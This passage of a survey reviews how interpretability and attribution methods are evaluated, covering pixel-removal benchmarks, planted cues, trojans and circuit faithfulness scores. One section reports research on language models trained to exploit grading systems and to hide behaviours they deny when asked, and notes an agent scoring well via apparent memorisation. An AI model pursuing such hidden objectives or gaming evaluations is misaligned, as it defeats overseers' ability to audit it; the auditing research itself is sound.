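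The success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad is also doubtful. Both removed whole objects, while the random ranking they beat removed scattered pixels, so part of their lead probably came from the shape of the removed regions. Shape may not explain all of it, though. With only 10 per cent of pixels removed, removing a random block on CUB-200 lowered accuracy by 9.7 points more than removing single pixels did. On Birdsnap, VarGrad of the gradient lowered it by 18.4 points more than the random ranking did. The comparison is rough because the datasets and training differed, but it suggests that VarGrad removed parts of the birds more often than a random block would. That wouldn't make its maps faithful, since a program that always outlined the bird would also do well, whatever the network used.

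The ranking also changes with the test. Rong and colleagues compared integrated gradients with its three noise-based variants on CIFAR-10. Plain integrated gradients came first and SmoothGrad last with ROAR's constant colour, but SmoothGrad came first and VarGrad last with ROAD's filling. However, SmoothGrad-Squared applied to guided backpropagation was still among the best of the eight methods. Other deletion-based scores also disagree, so a method's place in any one ranking is weak evidence about its faithfulness.

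Researchers still rely on ROAR. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls ROAR and its counterpart, which keeps the top-ranked pixels instead of removing them, "one of the more defensible faithfulness criteria", because retraining controls for the unfamiliarity of the altered images. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that removing the half of the pixels its new method ranked highest reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to about 30 per cent, lower than with any rival method. The paper concludes that its method most accurately identifies the features essential to the model's decisions. The score supports that conclusion only if the new maps are no smoother than the others, and even then the retrained networks may rely on different features from the original network.

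Song and colleagues recommend reporting total variation alongside ROAR and ROAD scores rather than abandoning either benchmark. Random blobs as smooth as the maps under test would also be a fairer baseline than random pixels.

Some of these problems disappear with tabular data. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) applies ROAR to tables of personal data, such as records used to predict high income. It averages the importance scores over everyone in the training data and replaces the same columns for each person, so the positions of the replaced values can't reveal anyone's label. Columns also have no neighbours to blur, unlike pixels. But if two columns contain much the same information, the retrained model can still switch from one to the other, and the researcher would know in advance which one the original model used only in a test with a planted signal.

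## Can interpretability methods find an answer planted in advance?

Researchers can test an explanation method by planting the answer in advance. They add a cue, such as a watermark, to the training pictures of one class, train a network, and check whether the method points to the cue. This avoids a problem with removing pixels and retraining, which can't show whether a saliency map is right because nobody knows which pixels the original network used.

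Planting a cue doesn't guarantee that the network uses it. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) imagine X-rays from a general hospital and a cancer centre, where the cancer centre puts a small timestamp in the corner of its images. A network trained on both sets could learn to look for the timestamp or to recognise tumours, as doctors do. An attribution map that ignores the timestamp would be wrong if the network relies on the timestamp, and right if it relies on the tumours. A planted-signal test therefore needs separate evidence that the network relies on the cue.

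### Objects pasted onto scenes

Yang and Kim (2019) introduced an early benchmark of this kind, BAM, in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*. They pasted ten kinds of object, such as dogs and backpacks, onto ten kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests, to make 100,000 pictures with every combination equally common. They then trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene.

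To check what each network used, it was tested on pictures with one part removed. The object network was 93.1 per cent accurate when grey replaced the scene, and the scene network was 95.5 per cent accurate when the object was missing. Without the part it was supposed to name, each network scored about 10 per cent, the same as guessing. That drop was inevitable, because an empty bedroom gives no clue to which object is missing. The high scores are better evidence of what the networks used, because they indicate that each could do without the other part.

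Yang and Kim claim only that objects matter more to the object network than to the scene network, not that they know exactly how important any pixel is. They average each map's scores over the object's pixels and subtract the scene network's average from the object network's. Of the saliency methods, GradCAM showed the largest difference. Guided backpropagation tended to give similar maps for both networks, as it had for trained and random ones.

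They also varied how useful a pasted dog was for identifying the scene. When dogs appeared only in bamboo forests, removing the dog lowered a scene classifier's accuracy on bamboo forests from 97 to 78 per cent. When dogs appeared in all ten kinds of scene, accuracy fell only from 95 to 93 per cent. GradCAM's scores for the dog followed this change closely, while guided backpropagation kept outlining the dog.

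Another BAM score, which uses only the scene network, measures how often a method rates the pasted object as less important than the scenery it covers. Every other result counts as a false positive. This assumes that the object matters less than the scenery in every picture. Removing the object made the network more confident in most pictures (86.7 per cent in the paper's text, 79.5 per cent in its table), but hardly changed its confidence in the rest, so even a perfect method might score below 100 per cent. The plain gradient did well on this score but poorly on the comparison between networks, so the choice of score affects which method looks best even when researchers know what each network relies on.

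### Leaving the cue as the only route to accuracy

Zhou and colleagues wanted to be sure that a network used the cue, so they made everything else in the picture useless. They took photographs of two similar bird species, kept each label with probability r and flipped it otherwise. A network that sees only the birds can then expect an accuracy of at most

p* = max(r, 1 − r)

With r = 0.5, the labels are random and p* is 50 per cent. They then altered every picture with a positive label, for example by adding a watermark or blurring the edges. A network that scores well above 50 per cent on new pictures must be using the alteration. With 200 test pictures, the chance of guessing 95 per cent of the labels correctly is less than one in 10⁴³.

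The right answer also has to include places where the cue is missing. Suppose one class has a watermark along the top edge and the other along the bottom. A network could look only at the top edge and choose the second class whenever it is empty. A faithful map of a picture from the second class would highlight the empty top edge, but a test that accepts only the visible watermark would mark it wrong. Zhou and colleagues therefore count every region that an alteration could affect, and measure the share of the map's total score that falls there:

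Attr% = Σ |sᵢ| over the affected region / Σ |sᵢ| over the whole picture

Here sᵢ is the score of pixel i. A perfect map of a network that uses only the alteration would get 100 per cent, and a random map would get roughly the percentage of the picture that the region covers.

They trained 100 networks with five kinds of alteration, and 70 of them were more than 95 per cent accurate. None of the five saliency methods consistently put close to 100 per cent of its score in the altered regions. The best was SHAP, which estimates each pixel's contribution by averaging over many combinations of the others. On average, it put 69 per cent of its score in the altered regions, which covered 40 per cent of the picture. The other 31 per cent fell on pixels that could not have contributed to these networks' high accuracy.

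The methods often did better when the clue was the presence of a watermark than when it was the absence of one. SHAP also found larger watermarks more easily than smaller ones, although people most need help finding cues they would otherwise overlook.

The same design can test attention weights directly. Zhou and colleagues assigned random labels to beer reviews, then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. A recurrent network with attention learned to predict the labels with over 97 per cent accuracy, which it could do only by using these articles. The articles made up 7.9 per cent of the words and received 8.6 per cent of the attention. Over 11 training runs, they received 10.3 per cent on average.

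Anyone who used the weights to find the important words would have missed the only ones that mattered. The network may have moved information about the articles to other positions, as in the earlier dispute over attention.

Some methods passed the test. Rationale models first select a few words and then classify the text from those words alone. On the beer reviews, all but one of these models selected the articles almost perfectly. But when only the articles in one half of each review matched the label, the models also selected some useless articles from the other half.

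### Backgrounds, mislabelled examples and human testers

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) used the background as the planted cue. In the training pictures, all the birds appeared against the sky and all the dogs in front of a bamboo forest. The network was 97 per cent accurate on backgrounds with no animal in them, so it had learned to use the background.

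The network may have learned to use the animals too. Zhou and colleagues trained a network on the same data and found that it could classify images accurately from the background alone or from the animal alone. For such a network, a map that highlights only the background is incomplete, yet the test treats it as ideal.

Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps from 15 attribution methods with two versions of the right answer, using SSIM, the similarity measure from the randomisation tests. All the methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98 on the more lenient version, and the paper concludes that they identify the background cue. But this version is based partly on each method's own map of the empty background, so a method scores higher if it gives similar maps with and without the animal.

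The stricter version marks the background as important and the animal as unimportant. VarGrad scored 0.98 on the lenient version but 0.075 on this one, and SmoothGrad-Squared fell from 0.89 to 0.063. The other methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70. The paper describes the evidence from the two versions as similar, which is not true of VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared. These two methods had done by far the best when Hooker and colleagues removed pixels and retrained.

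The study also tested whether maps reveal mislabelled training examples. The researchers flipped 10 per cent of the labels and compared the maps for the affected pictures with maps from a network trained on the correct labels. The two sets of maps were very similar, with SSIM scores from 0.73 to 0.99, so they would be little help in finding the errors. They may still have been faithful, because a wrong label need not change which pixels a network uses.

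In one study, 54 people saw a dog-breed classifier's predictions with saliency maps and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend it for sale. With gradient or SmoothGrad maps, the median rating was 4 for a normal network and 2 for one that relied on image backgrounds. With integrated gradients, the median was 3 for both. Participants firmly rejected a network trained on wrong labels, but most said they had based this on its predictions rather than the maps.

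### Cues that nobody suspects

In these tests, the researcher knows where to look. Someone checking a hospital's model usually doesn't know which cue to suspect, and may have no image that contains it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied this situation with X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. The cue they planted was a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background.

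The researchers checked directly whether each network relied on its cue. They took pictures that lacked the cue and that the network assigned to other classes, added the cue, and counted how many switched to the class associated with it. They classified a network as relying on the cue if more than 85 per cent of the pictures switched, and as normal if fewer than 10 per cent switched for every cue.

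Comparing the two kinds of network allowed false alarms to be measured. The table shows the similarity (SSIM) between maps of tagged pictures and a mask that highlights only the tag. A useful method would score high for the network that relies on the tag and low for the normal one.

| Method | Hand X-rays, relies on tag | Hand X-rays, normal | Dogs, relies on tag | Dogs, normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
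| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

On the hand X-rays, every method scored higher for the network that relied on the tag. On the dog photographs, the differences were small, and the gradient maps resembled the tag more closely for the network that ignored it. If a study had tested only networks that relied on the tag, guided backpropagation's 0.88 would have looked like a success. Blurred backgrounds were even harder to detect, and none of the methods reliably revealed them.

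To simulate a user who has never seen the cue, Adebayo and colleagues compared the two networks' maps of pictures without it. For the tag, similarity was between 0.32 and 0.42 for every method except guided backpropagation, where it was between 0.64 and 0.75. On the paper's scale, the lower range is weak similarity, so most of the maps differed between the networks. But a user normally has only one network, and a map of an untagged hand can't show that a tag would change the answer.

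They then asked 200 people to rate networks using different explanations, warning only some of them about possible cues. People who weren't warned gave the flawed network a median rating of 3 out of 5 with any of three kinds of explanation, and 4 without an explanation. The explanations made people somewhat more doubtful, but not enough to reject the network. Even among those who were warned, only the group using TCAV, which measures how strongly a network responds to a concept that the user names in advance, gave it a median below 3.

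*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion, arguing that some explanations may detect unknown cues effectively. It also compares explanations of flawed and normal networks, but proposes a score that applies to every type of explanation.

### Hidden triggers

Security researchers call a planted association a trojan. A network with a trojan behaves normally until a trigger appears, then gives an answer chosen by whoever planted it. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 trojans in an image network. One made the network answer "bullfrog" 95.8 per cent of the time when a smiley-face emoji appeared anywhere in a picture.

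Sixteen attribution methods were tested on the four trojans whose trigger was a small patch, using two networks and 100 pictures. Each method's attribution map was scored by its correlation with a mask that is 1 on the patch and 0 elsewhere. Only occlusion, which covers one part of the picture at a time and measures the change in the output, consistently beat an edge detector. Five other methods beat the edge detector on average, but only modestly. This was an easy version of the task, because every picture already contained the trigger.

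An earlier version of the comparison measured the average difference between each map and the mask instead. Most methods usually beat the edge detector, but all except one almost always did worse than a blank map. This measure favours a blank map because the patch is small. A patch of 64 by 64 pixels covers 8.2 per cent of a 224 by 224 picture, so a blank map has an average error of 0.082. A map that scores every patch pixel 1 and every other pixel 0.1 shows exactly where the patch is, but has a larger error of 0.092. Correlation is the fairer test here because that map's correlation with the mask is 1.

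Casper and colleagues also tested methods that generate pictures of a possible trigger without needing an example of it. They showed these pictures to 1,000 people and asked them to pick the real trigger from eight options. Random guessing would be right 12.5 per cent of the time. People did much better with the best methods, but no method led them to the right answer more than half the time on average. No method worked for triggers that changed the style of the whole picture, such as one that gave it the texture of elephant skin.

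### Language models built from known programs

To check a claim about a circuit, researchers need to know the computation inside the network as well as which part of the input matters. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) is a compiler that turns a short program, such as one that sorts a list or counts how often each word occurs, into the weights of a transformer. Because the compiler assigns each step to a component, researchers can compare a proposed circuit with the real one.

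Tracr compiles a program into a network where each variable has its own directions in the activations, whereas trained networks often seem to represent many things in overlapping directions. A method could do well on a compiled network because of this separation, or do badly because it depends on patterns that only training produces.

*InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) makes the test more realistic by training networks to perform a task while matching a chosen circuit. During training, the researchers run interchange interventions and penalise the network if it departs from the intended algorithm or if components outside the circuit affect the output. The resulting weights look more like an ordinary network's, but the training enforces a clean boundary around the circuit that a natural network may not have.

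### Auditing a model with a hidden objective

The same idea works with whole language models. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to seek high scores from the systems that grade models during training, including by exploiting those systems' supposed quirks, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three with access to its weights and training data found the objective, and the fourth, which could only question the model, did not.

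This result doesn't show how much interpretability tools contributed. The successful teams could use sparse autoencoders, but they could also search the training data, which included documents describing the quirks. A fairer comparison would give some teams the weights without the data and others the data without the weights.

*AuditBench* (2026) compares tools more systematically. It contains 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as opposing AI regulation, that the model doesn't admit to when asked directly. An AI agent investigates each model with different sets of tools. Interpretability tools sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that only prompt the model, especially those that use another model to write varied prompts. Some tools produced useful evidence on their own but did not make the agent more successful, so a tool's output and its value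 in an investigation need separate tests.

Models that learned a planted behaviour from synthetic documents were easier to audit than models that learned it from demonstrations. A success rate therefore depends partly on the training method, and naturally acquired objectives could be easier or harder to find than those planted by either method.

### Published findings as the answer key

Planting an answer takes work, so some researchers use published analyses of ordinary models as the answer key instead. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues did this with six circuit analyses in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026). They told an agent built on the language model Claude Opus 4.1 which components belonged to each circuit and asked it to work out what each component did. The agent could run experiments such as activation patching, and made 6,382 tool calls. Another language model,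 GPT-5, matched the agent's descriptions with the published ones.

The agent appeared competitive with the human experts, but so did a simpler system that was given a fixed set of experimental results and wrote its descriptions in one pass. Choosing its own experiments gave the agent no consistent advantage on this measure. A high score is also easier to get by chance when there are fewer possible matches. Matching descriptions at random would be right about half the time on one circuit, which had only two groups of components, but less often on another, which had seven.

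The published answers could be wrong or incomplete. One paper had described an attention head in the small language model Pythia-160M as a previous-token head, one that attends to the word or word piece just before the current one. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show this. Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary text passages and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42 per cent of cases. An agent that reported this accurately could lose marks for disagreeing with the published answer.

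An agent can also score well without discovering anything. Claude Opus 4.1 showed signs of having memorised the published findings for at least one task, and it could guess others from superficial cues. To test for this, researchers could give the agent experimental results from the wrong components. If its descriptions still matched the published ones, it could not have got them from the experiments.

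Haklay and colleagues propose a score that doesn't need published answers. It checks whether components that supposedly do the same job are interchangeable in the model. The researchers acknowledge that the score doesn't solve every problem they found.

### How much does failing an easy test prove?

The main objection to planted answers is that they may be unlike anything a network learns naturally. A watermark has clear edges and a fixed meaning, whereas a natural cue may be faint, spread over the picture and mixed with legitimate evidence. Yang and Kim concede that success on their benchmark doesn't guarantee success on real pictures, but argue that a method that fails an easier test is likely to fail harder ones.

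This reply is persuasive when the planted task is an easier version of the real one. In the bird experiments, the networks depended almost entirely on one known region, and a method only had to assign its score to that region. If a method spreads much of its score over irrelevant pixels even then, there is little reason to expect it to be accurate when a network combines several cues.

The reply is weaker when the planted task is different rather than easier. Occlusion did well on patches that were a convenient size to cover, but Casper and colleagues note that it struggles with very small or large features and with combinations of features, so a benchmark with other triggers might rank it lower. They also say that networks tend to learn trojans especially strongly, which probably makes trojans easier to find than ordinary faults, but they are unsure how much a failure on their benchmark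 counts against a tool.

Making planted cues more natural also makes the right answer less certain. For one trojan, Casper and colleagues relabelled photographs that already contained a fork as "cicada", without adding anything to the picture. This is much closer to how a network might pick up a false association on its own. But forks produced the answer "cicada" only 30.8 per cent of the time, while the smiley face produced "bullfrog" 95.8 per cent of the time. If a map of one of the fork photographs doesn't highlight the fork, the method may have missed it, or the network may not have used it in that picture.

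## Why do measures of faithfulness disagree?

Few networks are built so that the correct explanation is known in advance, so researchers usually judge explanations of ordinary networks by a score. They alter the parts of the input that an explanation marks as important, or alter everything else, and measure how the output changes. Many such scores are called faithfulness, and they often rank the same explanations differently.

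### The common scores

Suppose an explanation picks out a set R of words or pixels in an input x, and p is the probability the model gives to its original answer. DeYoung and colleagues proposed two scores in 2020:

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without R)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(R alone)

Comprehensiveness is the drop in the predicted class's probability when researchers remove the features an explanation cites, so a high value is good. Sufficiency is the drop when they keep only those features, so a low value is good. If an explanation scores every word, researchers treat the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of words in turn as the cited features and average the results.

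Deletion and insertion curves follow the output step by step. For a deletion curve, researchers remove pixels from an image a few at a time, starting with the most important. For an insertion curve, they start with a blank image and restore the pixels in the same order. With L steps, the area under either curve is roughly

[f(x₀) + f(x₁) + … + f(x_L)] / (L + 1)

where f(xₖ) is the model's output after k steps. A good map has a small area for deletion and a large one for insertion. Some papers combine the two, as *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) does by subtracting the deletion area from the insertion area.

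To score a circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it and measure how much of the behaviour remains. A language model gives each possible next word a raw score, called a logit. If the full model puts the right name 4 logits ahead of the wrong one, and the circuit alone puts it 3 ahead, the circuit retains 75 per cent of the behaviour.

### A model for which two scores give opposite rankings

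Suppose a model has four inputs and outputs 1 if x₁ and x₂ are both 1 or if x₃ and x₄ are both 1. Otherwise it outputs 0. All four inputs start at 1, and removing an input means setting it to 0.

| Explanation | Output with these inputs alone | Output without them | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {x₁, x₂} | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| {x₁, x₃} | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

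The explanation {x₁, x₂} gets the best possible score on sufficiency and {x₁, x₃} gets the worst, while comprehensiveness reverses the order. Both scores are correct. The inputs x₁ and x₂ together give a complete reason for the output, but removing them leaves a second reason intact. Removing x₁ and x₃ breaks both reasons, though these two inputs don't give either reason in full.

Reporting both scores helps, but it doesn't show which explanation is right. The set {x₁, x₂, x₃} scores perfectly on both, even though it leaves out x₄, which has exactly the same role in the model as x₃.

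Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, call two scores rank-non-equivalent if they put two explanations of the same output in opposite orders for at least one model and input. They show that this holds for every pair among sufficiency, comprehensiveness and a third score, infidelity:

infidelity = average of (φ · I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²

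Here φ is the list of importance scores, I is a change to the input, and s is the model's output. The explanation predicts that s will fall by φ · I, and infidelity is the average squared error of that prediction, so lower is better.

Infidelity can also rank the same explanations differently depending on which changes the researcher tries. In the four-input model, removing any one input leaves the output at 1, so if the researcher tries only single removals, the best explanation gives every input an importance of zero. If the researcher instead removes all four together, the output falls by 1. An explanation that gives each input an importance of 1/4 then has an error of zero, while the all-zero explanation has an error of 1.

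### How often do the scores agree?

One counterexample shows that two scores can disagree, but not how often. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, measured this for a small image network trained on CIFAR-10. They used four saliency methods and an edge detector to make maps of 10,000 test pictures, then scored every map in several ways.

Two of the scores came from deleting 100 pixels one after another, starting with either the most important or the least important. A third was the correlation between a pixel's importance and the change in output when that pixel alone was replaced. For each kind of map, the team calculated the rank correlation between pairs of scores across the pictures.

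| Pair of scores | Range of correlations |
|---|---|
| Single pixels, and most important first | 0.00 to 0.34 |
| Single pixels, and least important first | −0.22 to −0.09 |
| Most important first, and least important first | 0.11 to 0.77 |
| Most important first, filled with the average colour, and the same filled with random colours | 0.57 to 0.77 |

Even the last pair, which differs only in the colour of the replacement pixels, agrees only moderately.

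The third row may be worse than it looks. When the least important pixels are deleted first, a smaller drop in the output indicates a better map, but the paper doesn't mention reversing the sign. If the team correlated the raw scores, the 0.77 for SHAP means that its maps tended to do well under one deletion order on the same pictures where they did badly under the other. This is possibly because some pictures are easy to disrupt whichever pixels are deleted, in which case both scores partly measure the picture rather than the map.

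The average rankings of the methods conflicted too. Gradient × input and SHAP ranked highest when the most important pixels were replaced first, but the edge detector and another method with edge-like maps ranked highest when the least important were replaced first. Tomsett and colleagues attribute part of this conflict to the colour used to replace pixels. Edge-like maps give low importance to large areas of even colour, and replacing those areas with an average colour removes little information that the network uses. An edge detector can therefore get an excellent score even though it does not use the network at all.

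A single score also ranked the methods differently from one picture to the next. The team measured how consistent the rankings were with Krippendorff's α, which is 1 when every picture produces the same ranking and 0 when the rankings agree no more than by chance. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable, and the highest value in the study was 0.48. So the method with the best average score may do worse than others on the one picture a user cares about. These results come from one network and one dataset, and the paper presents them as an illustration of what can go wrong.

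### Scoring the scores

If scores conflict, researchers need some way to decide which to trust. In *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, Chan, Kong and Liang (2022) compared four explanations of a network's prediction for the film review "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". They ranked the explanations by sufficiency, and again by the share of words they had to delete, most important first, before the prediction changed. The explanation from LIME, which fits a simple linear model around the input, ranked last on sufficiency and first on the deletion measure. Another explanation did the opposite, and the other two stayed in the middle. The rank correlation between the two orders is −0.8.

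One study compared six scores by their diagnosticity, the probability that a score rates a more faithful explanation above a less faithful one. Nobody knows which of two real explanations is more faithful, so the study paired each real explanation with random importance values and assumed that the real one was more faithful. With 8,000 pairs for each model and dataset, comprehensiveness rated the real explanation higher about 76 per cent of the time and sufficiency about 74 per cent. A score based on whether deleting the single most important word changes the answer did so only 8 to 10 per cent of the time. This is far below the 50 per cent expected by chance, mainly because deleting one word seldom changes the answer for either explanation, which leaves the two tied.

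The test assumes that real explanations beat random ones, which Hooker and colleagues' results put in doubt for some saliency methods on images. It may also favour certain scores, such as comprehensiveness. One of the methods that supplied the real explanations measures a word's importance by how much the probability drops when that word is deleted, which is close to how comprehensiveness is defined.

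The figures also differ between studies. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) reports a diagnosticity of 0.394 for normalised comprehensiveness and 0.349 for normalised sufficiency, about half of what Chan and colleagues found for the original versions. Normalised versions usually set negative values to zero, which creates ties that may explain some of the gap. The paper's own "soft" versions, which account for the size of the importance values, reached 0.529 and 0.462. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) extends diagnosticity to explanations in ordinary language, and edits the models to create pairs of faithful and unfaithful explanations.

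Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, test a score without needing to know which explanation is better. They check whether the score stays stable under a tiny change to the picture or the network, and whether it responds to a change big enough to alter the prediction. In their motivating example, a digit classifier, the gradient ranks first of three methods by one faithfulness score and last by another.

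On ImageNet, they averaged the results of these checks into a mark between 0 and 1. Pixel-flipping, a deletion score, got 0.698, and faithfulness correlation got 0.480. Faithfulness correlation compares the total importance of random groups of pixels with the change in output when those groups are replaced.

For one component of the mark, Hedström and colleagues counted how often three explanation methods kept their ranks after a tiny change. With random ranking, they would do so a third of the time. Under pixel-flipping, they did so about 71 per cent of the time, and under faithfulness correlation, 33 to 34 per cent. On this evidence, faithfulness correlation's ranking of the three methods on a given picture was practically arbitrary.

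Stability alone doesn't make a score valid. A score that measures a map's complexity kept every rank after the tiny changes, but complexity has nothing to do with whether the map is faithful.

### What replaces a removed feature

The value that replaces a removed pixel can make an image unfamiliar to the network. It can also change which explanation counts as best, even in a model so simple that unfamiliar inputs cause no trouble.

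*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) proves that the best attribution method depends on how features are removed in linear models, whose output is a weighted sum Σ wᵢxᵢ. Setting feature i to zero changes the output by wᵢxᵢ, so methods that multiply the gradient by the input give the best order for deletion. Adding a random amount ξ to the feature changes the output by wᵢξ, regardless of xᵢ, so the plain gradient gives the best order. With weights of 3 and 1 and inputs of 1 and 5, setting the second feature to zero changes the output more than setting the first to zero (5 against 3), but adding ξ to the first feature changes it three times as much as adding ξ to the second.

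Picard and colleagues then compared more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet50, using over 2,000 ImageNet photographs and several kinds of replacement, including single colours, noise and shuffled pixels. The deletion ranking depended heavily on the replacement, while the insertion ranking was much more stable. The insertion curve starts from an image made entirely of replacement pixels, and 80 per cent of the area under it came from images far from the network's normal data. They conclude that the insertion ranking is stable because insertion favours whichever method brings the image closer to normal data in the fewest steps.

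The network also confidently assigned a class to most of the images that contained only replacement pixels, so a curve that is supposed to start from no evidence often starts from a confident prediction.

### Scores that rise on unfamiliar text

A score can also go up for reasons unrelated to the explanation. In *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022) trained BERT to judge the sentiment of one kind of review and tested it on others. In many cases, the explanations' faithfulness scores were higher on the unfamiliar reviews, although the researchers had expected them to be lower.

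They used normalised scores, which compare each drop in probability with the drop for a blank text:

normalised comprehensiveness = (drop without R) / (drop for a blank text)

normalised sufficiency = 1 − (drop with R alone) / (drop for a blank text)

Higher is better for both measures. The table shows results for a model trained on Yelp reviews. DeepLift and scaled attention (attention weights multiplied by their gradients) are two of the study's five methods. The random columns use random importance values.

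| Test reviews | Model's F1 | Sufficiency, random | Sufficiency, scaled attention | Comprehensiveness, random | Comprehensiveness, DeepLift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 96.9 | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| SST (film-review sentences) | 86.8 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| IMDb | 88.6 | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.23 |

DeepLift's comprehensiveness rises from 0.16 to 0.21 and 0.23 on the unfamiliar reviews, but the score for random values rises just as much, so DeepLift's lead over them stays at 0.04. On the SST sentences, scaled attention's sufficiency rises from 0.32 to 0.45, while its lead over random values falls from 0.09 to 0.04. Someone who saw only the raw scores would conclude that the explanations had improved.

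The normalisation may contribute to the rise. If a model is less sure of its answers on unfamiliar text, a blank text causes a smaller drop in confidence, and dividing by that smaller drop gives a higher score. For example, a drop of 0.2 gives a score of 0.25 when the blank text causes a drop of 0.8, but 0.4 when the blank text causes a drop of 0.5.

Chrysostomou and Aletras recommend trusting a method on unfamiliar data only if it beats random values. Several of the methods they tested did not. When they trained the model on reviews of musical instruments and tested it on reviews of groceries, comprehensiveness was 0.27 for random values, 0.22 for attention and 0.25 for DeepLift.

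### Circuit scores depend on the ablation

Researchers who score a circuit must make even more choices. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) list six, including whether to ablate whole components or single connections between them, what value to replace them with, and whether to ablate at every word or only at certain positions. They reviewed seven earlier studies and found that no two made the same choices.

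Their main case is the best-known circuit in a language model, the parts of GPT-2 that complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary". Wang and colleagues, who identified the circuit in 2023, ablated the rest of the model by replacing its activations with averages. They reported that the circuit retained 87 per cent of the full model's lead for the right name over the wrong one.

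Miller and colleagues changed one choice in the ablation method at a time. The faithfulness score rose when they ablated connections instead of whole components. It fell when they inserted activations from another sentence instead of averages, and also when they ablated at every word position. Some combinations of choices gave scores above 100 per cent, and others gave scores below 0. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as a set of connections at particular positions, but the test that best matches this description gave a median score well over 100 per cent.

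Even the order of averaging and dividing can change the score. Suppose the full model's lead for the right name is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit's lead is 3 and 2. Averaging the leads first gives 2.5/2.5, or 100 per cent. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75 and 200, which average 137.5. Wang and colleagues averaged the leads first, and calculating the percentages first gives a substantially higher figure for their circuit too.

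The average also hides large differences between prompts. Scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few prompts scored tens of thousands of per cent, probably because the full model's lead was close to zero. A circuit can therefore match the model on average while overshooting on some prompts and failing on others.

Some of these choices change which circuit is correct. One network built with the Tracr compiler computes what share of the characters so far are "x". One of its connections carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input of a given length. The circuit therefore doesn't need that connection if researchers replace its activations with those from another input of the same length, but does need it if they replace them with zeros, which removes the position information. An earlier study counted the connection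 as part of the correct circuit but searched for circuits by inserting activations from other inputs, and its three search methods seemed to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of replacement to define the correct circuit and to search for it, all three methods recovered it perfectly.

### Fixing the choices in a benchmark

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for mechanistic interpretability, deal with this by making many of the choices in advance. Every test input has a fixed partner, such as the same question with its answers in a different order, which supplies the replacement activations. The basic score is

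f = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing))

where m is the gap between the logits of two competing answers, and "nothing" is the model with every component ablated. A circuit with f = 1 matches the full model.

They found that researchers had used the word "faithfulness" for two different aims: finding the components that help with a task, and finding all those that affect it, including harmful ones. They therefore split the score in two. Both versions average over circuits of many sizes, where k is the share of the model's connections in the circuit:

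CPR = ∫ f dk (higher is better)

CMD = ∫ |1 − f| dk (0 is best)

CPR and CMD can reverse a ranking, just as sufficiency and comprehensiveness do. Suppose one method's circuits have f = 1.5 at every size because they leave out components that hurt performance, while another's have f = 0.9. The first method has a CPR of 1.5 and a CMD of 0.5, and the second has a CPR of 0.9 and a CMD of 0.1. The first ranks higher on CPR, which rewards high performance, and the second ranks higher on CMD, which rewards performance close to the full model's.

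With the choices fixed, the methods get clearly different scores. Random circuits had a CMD between 0.68 and 0.75. The best method overall, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing each connection's activation, scored between 0.00 and 0.22.

A fixed test still favours methods that resemble it. The benchmark scores circuits by inserting activations from the partner input. As Mueller and colleagues expected, methods that search the same way did better than those that insert averages. For one gradient method on GPT-2's name task, CMD was 0.03 with partner activations and 0.29 with averages. The researchers also tested the methods on a network trained to contain a known circuit, where they could check directly whether a method scored the right connections higher. On that network, the version with averages did slightly better (0.78 against 0.73, where 1 is perfect).

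Testing every connection by actual patching had the best CMD on the name task in GPT-2, at 0.02, but scored only 0.28 on the known circuit, below the 0.44 of random scores. This comparison is only suggestive because the two networks differ and the method is so slow that the team gave it fewer examples. Still, this result and the earlier finding that many circuits in one network can all score perfectly are reasons not to treat a low CMD as proof that a method has found the right connections.

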